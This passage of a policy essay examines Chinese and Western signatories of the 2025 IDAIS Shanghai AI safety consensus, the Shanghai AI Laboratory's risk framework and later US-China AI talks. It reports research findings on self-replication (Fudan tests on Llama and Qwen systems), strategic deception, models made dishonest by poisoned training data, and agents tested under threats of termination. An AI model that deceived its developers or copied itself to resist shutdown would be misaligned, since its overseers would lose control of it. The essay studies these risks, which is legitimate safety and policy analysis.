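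Zhou proposed the "AI-45° Law" at WAIC in July 2024. *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (Xinhua Silk Road, 2025) describes it as a graph with performance on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. Over the long term, AI should develop along a 45-degree line, so that each gain in performance comes with an equal gain in safety. Short departures are acceptable, but if development stays below the line for long, systems are too powerful for the available safeguards. If it stays above the line, Zhou thinks safety is holding back useful technology.

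The law is better as a statement of priorities than as a measurement. Safety and performance have no common unit, so the angle depends on the scale chosen for each axis. The law is also less strict than Russell's demand that developers prove a system safe before releasing it, since a developer may fall below the line for a while. That could be dangerous if a single powerful system can cause a catastrophe.

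At WAIC in 2025, Zhou added a scale from L1 to L5 that matches safety standards to levels of general AI. At L4, which he calls "Architect", a system outperforms 99 per cent of human experts in many fields. According to Concordia AI, he said that such a system should have "evolutionary reflective capabilities" to keep it safe, which seems to mean that it should examine and correct its own behaviour as it develops. This would help with honest mistakes but would be little use if the system were deceiving its developers, because it would be checking itself.

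Zhou also announced SafeWork, a set of four projects:

- F1 is a framework for managing severe risks, written with Concordia AI.
- V1 applies formal verification, or mathematical proof, to code written by AI agents.
- T1 is a platform for training safe reasoning models more quickly.
- R1 is a reasoning model that the laboratory trained with rewards for safe behaviour.

V1 comes closest to the guarantees that Yao finds missing, although a proof that a model's code is correct is not a proof about the model. Safety was only one of seven areas in which the laboratory presented results at WAIC, according to the Xuhui district government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025).

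### The test of 18 models

The framework begins with three questions about any danger: where people will deploy the model, who or what poses the threat, and which capability would make the harm possible. For a cyberattack, the answers might be a model with internet access, a criminal gang and the ability to write working attack code. The laboratory uses these answers to set a red line at outcomes it considers intolerable and a yellow line at early warning signs.

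A model below both lines is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with routine monitoring. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is under control.

In July 2025, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) applied these zones to 18 models, eight Chinese and ten Western. None crossed a red line. In February 2026, version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reassessed five of the seven areas with 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

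| Area | July 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line | Models solved simpler hacking exercises but failed those that needed long planning |
| Biological and chemical risks | The laboratory could not rule out yellow for most models | No update |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow | Newer reasoning models were much more persuasive |
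| Strategic deception | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | Flawed data making up 1 to 5 per cent of the training examples was enough to make models dishonest on other subjects |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line | Agents picked up unsafe habits from their own memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | New tests in which agents faced repeated threats of termination |
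| Collusion between AI agents | No zone given | No update |

Liu and colleagues also tested remedies. One training method reduced other models' influence on a model's opinions by up to 62 per cent. Reminding agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection against the unsafe habits.

The 2025 results are more reassuring than they should be. The laboratory tested OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were not those companies' strongest models then. Newer models also scored worse on safety than older ones in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. The green rating for cyber offence is out of date, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a year later.

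The yellow ratings for deception and self-replication modestly support what the Consensus's signatories claimed about today's systems. Lu Chaochao, who signed the Consensus, co-wrote the 2026 version with Zhou and others. That version warns about deception and self-replication and ends with a call for collective action, so it is less likely that Zhou left the Consensus unsigned because he doubted the danger.

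Elmgren and colleagues consider the framework and tests a significant step for China, in part because the laboratory studied risks similar to those American and British evaluators study and used British testing software. They still consider Chinese safety work much less mature than American work.

### CAICT, StepFun and Fudan

Wei Kai and Hu Naying work at CAICT, the think tank that led the drafting of the voluntary safety commitments released at WAIC in 2025. In the text published by Secrss, companies promise, among other things, to appoint someone responsible for safety and to have experts attack their models before each release. This is close to the safety assurance in the Consensus, but the commitments focus largely on reliability in fields such as medicine and finance and do not mention loss of control. At the same WAIC session, CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that advanced AI could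 help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. CAICT advises the government and helps set technical standards, so its staff could turn parts of the Consensus into rules.

Zhu Yibo's company, StepFun, builds large models, so mandatory evaluations would apply to its products. By signing, he therefore commits to more than an academic would.

The two Fudan signatories are Gao Qiqi, who studies international relations, and Pan Xudong, who tests models. In December 2024, Pan and three colleagues reported that AI systems built on two open models had already crossed the red line for self-replication. A system using Meta's Llama 3.1 70B made a working copy of itself in half of the trials, and one using Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B did so in nine out of ten.

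The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested the same two models seven months later and found that neither had crossed a red line. The software around a model greatly affects the results of such tests. The teams also used different criteria: Pan's team counted any live, separate copy, while the laboratory was concerned with copies on other machines without human supervision. Both teams think self-replication should be a red line, but they disagree about where to draw it. The global red lines in the Consensus would face the same disagreement, even before rival governments became involved.

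### Development and access

These figures see the danger much as the Western signatories do. Yao's demand for guarantees is close to Russell's, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for the deception that worries Hinton and Bengio. But the Chinese figures give more weight to who benefits from AI. In Paris, Yao called for talks between developing countries and those with advanced AI, and for students from poorer countries to train abroad. In its founding document, CnAISDA asks leading countries to help others build AI infrastructure and safety-testing platforms. The network's name reflects the balance between these concerns, with "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

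Access can be compatible with safety, because a country with its own testing platform can check the models it imports. China also gains customers and diplomatic support by offering AI to poorer countries.

The two aims conflict most over open models, which anyone can download and modify. Many of the leading ones are Chinese. Bengio has warned that openly releasing increasingly powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Fu disputed this in her 2025 article. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency helps people find problems.

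Fu is right that outsiders can examine an open model more thoroughly than one they can reach only through a company's website. But if they find a problem, nobody can recall the copies, whereas a company can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. Fu's argument is also hard to reconcile with CnAISDA's founding document, which calls for the ability to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models".

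Some Chinese organisations have since taken up the problem. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a collaboration between Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops open models. A developer's most important safety decision about such a model is whether to release it, because most later safeguards depend on the cooperation of whoever downloads it.

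## What Chinese and Western participation showed

Optimists see the names on the Consensus as evidence that senior Chinese and Western scientists fear losing control of AI and that Chinese officials are listening to them. Sceptics reply that the signatories have no power to bind anyone, that many had signed similar statements before, and that Chinese officials may mean something different by "control".

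Concordia AI took an optimistic view, writing in its newsletter that the dialogue reflected "a growing consensus" among leading Chinese and international experts on how severe extreme AI risks are. It is not a neutral judge, since its chief executive signed the Consensus, but it conceded that much of the document echoed earlier statements. It considered one claim new: that some of today's systems already undermine their creators' safety efforts, whereas earlier statements had treated the risks as largely in the future.

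The organisers' summaries support this. In Beijing in March 2024, the signatories had already asked for red lines against systems that copy themselves, seek power or deceive their creators. In Venice that September, they asked for safety assurance and research on verification. Signing a claim about present systems is a greater commitment than signing a warning about future ones, because other researchers can test the claim now.

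### Who returned and who was new

IDAIS lists the signatories of its first four statements. The table counts people by place of work.

| Dialogue | Signatories | At Chinese institutions | Had signed an earlier IDAIS statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | 4 | None (first dialogue) |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 | 11 |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 11 | 16 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 | 21 |

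Six people are on all four lists: Yao, Bengio, Russell, Hadfield, Gleave and Heide. Zhang Ya-Qin may be a seventh. The organisers left him off their Venice list but wrote in their account of the meeting that he took part, and FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* names him as a signatory.

Most of the Shanghai signatories had signed an earlier statement, as sceptics point out, but the share was much higher among those working outside China (14 of 17) than among those in China (7 of 15). The eight new signatories in China were Xu Wei, Zhu Yibo, Wei Kai, Hu Naying, Gao Qiqi, Pan Xudong, Fu Jie and Tse.

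Geography probably explains some of this. Xu and Fu Jie work for the Shanghai hosts, Gao and Pan work for a university in the city, and Zhu's company, StepFun, is based there. The Beijing list similarly included several people from Beijing institutions who had not signed in Oxford.

Some of the newly listed people had also already taken a public position. Gao was a co-author of the 2024 *Science* paper, along with Hinton, Yao, Russell and Hadfield, according to the University of Oxford (2024). Tse, like Yao and Bengio, signed the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025), a warning from the American security non-profit NTI dated a week before the dialogue. The most important additions are therefore Wei and Hu, from the standards-setting think tank CAICT, and Zhu, from StepFun. Neither organisation appears on the earlier lists.

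Ten people at Chinese institutions who had signed an earlier statement did not sign the one in Shanghai. Two of them, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang HongJiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, had signed all three earlier statements. The others include Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan, also of the Beijing Academy, Zhang Peng and Tang Jie of the AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. The Shanghai list added a standards body but had no one from Zhipu or ByteDance, two important Chinese developers.

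The organisers don't say whom they invited, so these absences don't show that anyone withdrew. Western signatories also change from one statement to the next. Dawn Song of Berkeley, for example, signed the first two statements but neither of the next two. Around the time of WAIC 2025, Zeng said he wanted AI safety organisations in several countries to work together, according to Briefly's *Inside the Summit Where China Pitched Its AI Agenda to the World*. Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.AI, later worked with Concordia AI on the framework for open models.

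Selection bias is a bigger problem for the optimists. A scientist who thinks loss of control is science fiction is unlikely to attend a meeting about it or be invited, so the lists don't measure how common the fear is among AI researchers in either country.

### Access to officials

After their technical discussions, the scientists presented the Consensus to senior Chinese officials and executives of Chinese technology companies. IDAIS does not name the officials or the companies. It does not mention any reaction in its account of the Shanghai meeting, although it wrote in its account of the Beijing meeting that officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing statement.

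Hinton's own meetings are better documented. Before WAIC he met Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai, together with Yao, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie of Microsoft. Chen sits on the Politburo, the body of the Communist Party's 24 highest-ranking officials. During the conference Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology.

Concordia AI quotes from the official accounts of both meetings. Chen said Shanghai was promoting "scientific innovation alongside safety governance", and Long said China attached great importance to both development and safety. Hinton told Long that AI "must remain under human control". The accounts don't specify which risks were discussed. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, since he often talked about it in public. That is likely, but it would show only what the officials heard. In the passages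 Concordia AI quotes, neither official endorses any of the Consensus's requests.

A warning from Zheng Nanning, who did not sign, is better evidence of concern among people close to China's leadership. Zheng, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. At WAIC he warned that AI could develop beyond what humans can predict and control once it directed its own training. Concordia AI knew of no earlier public comments by him on the safety of advanced AI.

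Premier Li Qiang also told the conference that people should always control AI. But Concordia AI found his main messages very similar to the previous year's, so his speech is poor evidence that the scientists had changed anyone's mind.

American policy that month was more openly competitive. On 23 July, the second day of the dialogue, the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". It called for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. It also supported research on controlling AI systems and testing of advanced models for national security risks, so the two governments disagreed more about cooperation than about whether AI needs testing. The Western signatories had presented their demands to the Chinese government, but the organisers report no such presentation to the American government and no meetings with its officials after the dialogue.

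### What the signatories backed next

In September 2025, Hinton and Bengio signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Russell's research centre helped to organise. The call asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state signed it, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments. The Consensus had made a similar request for red lines, but without a deadline.

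Hinton and Bengio both signed the next month's call to ban superintelligence, according to Turning Point USA, a conservative advocacy group. The organisers' summary of the Consensus contains nothing as strong as a ban, so a Shanghai signature is not evidence of support for one.

The next IDAIS meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua University reported that all four founders signed the meeting's statement. It focused instead on attacks by criminals, terrorists or lone individuals who use AI to break into computer systems or, later, to make biological weapons.

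In their statement, printed in full in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the signatories put cyberattacks first because they expected groups with minimal capacity to gain some state-level attack capabilities within a year. They wrote that advanced models could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They thought biological misuse was developing more slowly, although in two years models had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them on tasks such as laboratory troubleshooting.

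Ten days before the meeting, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws, as Herzog, Berke and colleagues reported in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (2026). The restriction may explain the urgent tone, but it probably doesn't explain the choice of subject, because organisers usually settle the theme of an international meeting more than ten days ahead, and Yao and Bengio had already signed NTI's warning about biology.

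The new subject also suits diplomacy. A government can doubt that AI will escape control and still fear that criminals will use it to shut down a hospital or power grid. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains from such attacks, and both can help prevent them without agreeing on what motivates an AI system. The signatories kept their earlier concern about loss of control, since they described the trouble in cybersecurity as a warning about that too.

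Their requests had also become more specific. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They considered delay particularly important for open models. Yao and Zhang signed this, although China's leading developers rely heavily on open models and Fu Ying had defended openness a year earlier. Their signatures are stronger evidence of agreement than signatures on a general warning would be, because the request could hurt companies in their own country.

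### What Chinese leaders mean by control

In his keynote speech at WAIC in July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as translated in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to halt superintelligence development, took this as a warning that AI could escape human control.

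Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies was more careful in the DigiChina collection. She agreed that the words were new, calling them Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. But "control" has had several meanings in Chinese AI policy, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech used a broad definition that included preserving human judgement and power. Arcesati therefore doubted that China's leaders were worried about alignment in the way the signatories are.

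As with the word *anquan*, the meaning affects whether officials would test for politically sensitive answers or for deception and resistance to being shut down. Xi asked for new laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which could serve either purpose.

Specialists also disagreed about how far attitudes had changed. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the same collection, saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift", partly because Xi had given AI risks more prominence than leaders usually do. At a meeting summarised in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), some participants thought Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only once they saw evidence of artificial general intelligence, while others thought American actions and new models had already begun to change policymakers' minds.

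Participants at that meeting also saw the World AI Cooperation Organization as more about appearances than clear commitments. China had proposed it at WAIC in 2025, and 29 countries agreed to establish it a year later, but no Western country had joined.

Stronger evidence on wording came in November 2026, when *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" The essay warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

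The essay hardly seems to be about censorship or domestic chips, and its claim about present models is very close to the one the Shanghai signatories made 16 months earlier. The sceptics' objection about the meaning of "control" was a good one in July 2025, but it was therefore weaker by the end of 2026. They can still reply that an essay is not a regulation, and that the test is whether Chinese developers have to do anything differently.

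### Talks between the two governments

The United States and China had already held official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment says they failed because the two sides expected different things: the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

Interest revived in 2026. Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February, Concordia AI reported. In May, Xi and President Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), published by Tsinghua CISS, which Fu leads.

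On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal did not include chip controls. Leaving them out avoided the dispute that had undermined the Geneva talks and was consistent with Fu's advice to treat catastrophic risks separately from the rivalry. The Chinese side disclosed less, and the official notice in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions the discussions but not their content.

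Trump and Xi then met at the White House. Their summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). According to the Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), the two governments did agree to discuss the technology's risks and benefits, with another round of talks in November, and to open a channel for incidents.

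Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports his speech, adds that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

These talks address some of the same issues as the Consensus but fall well short of what its signatories wanted. An alert channel helps after something has gone wrong, whereas red lines are meant to prevent it. Neither government has offered to let an international body verify what its developers do. In the United States, Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. According to Brookings, the order expressly rules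 out mandatory licensing. The Consensus's signatories had wanted safety evaluations to be compulsory.

### Did the dialogue cause any of this?

Much of what followed the dialogue resembles what its signatories had asked for, but the Consensus they signed may not have caused it. Some of them seem to have had influence before they went to Shanghai. In June 2025, a month before the meeting, the Carnegie Endowment suggested, based on a speech by Xi, that the experts behind CnAISDA might already be shaping the leadership's thinking. Most of those experts later signed the Consensus, but they could have given the government the same advice without it.

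Other plausible causes are unrelated to scientists' statements. Lu argues that Chinese leaders could treat the risks of advanced models as distant while their own models lagged, and had more reason to engage once their models approached the frontier. The incidents of 2026 gave both governments something concrete to worry about. The talks between them also had other supporters. Fu's centre at Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution have run their own dialogue on AI since October 2019.

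These scientists' clearest influence on Chinese rules came through the international safety reports rather than the Shanghai meeting. Participants in the Brookings discussion said that Chinese AI law now uses the reports' categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. Bengio led one of these reports, and Zhang advised on it. A detailed assessment that gives officials categories they can use in a law may well have more effect than a short statement, even one signed by famous people.

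The Consensus may still have had some influence. The scientists put it in front of officials and executives, one of whom may have acted on it. But nobody has published a study of the Consensus like the one by Singer and colleagues on CnAISDA's origins. Without such a study, the timing shows at most that the signatories were early.
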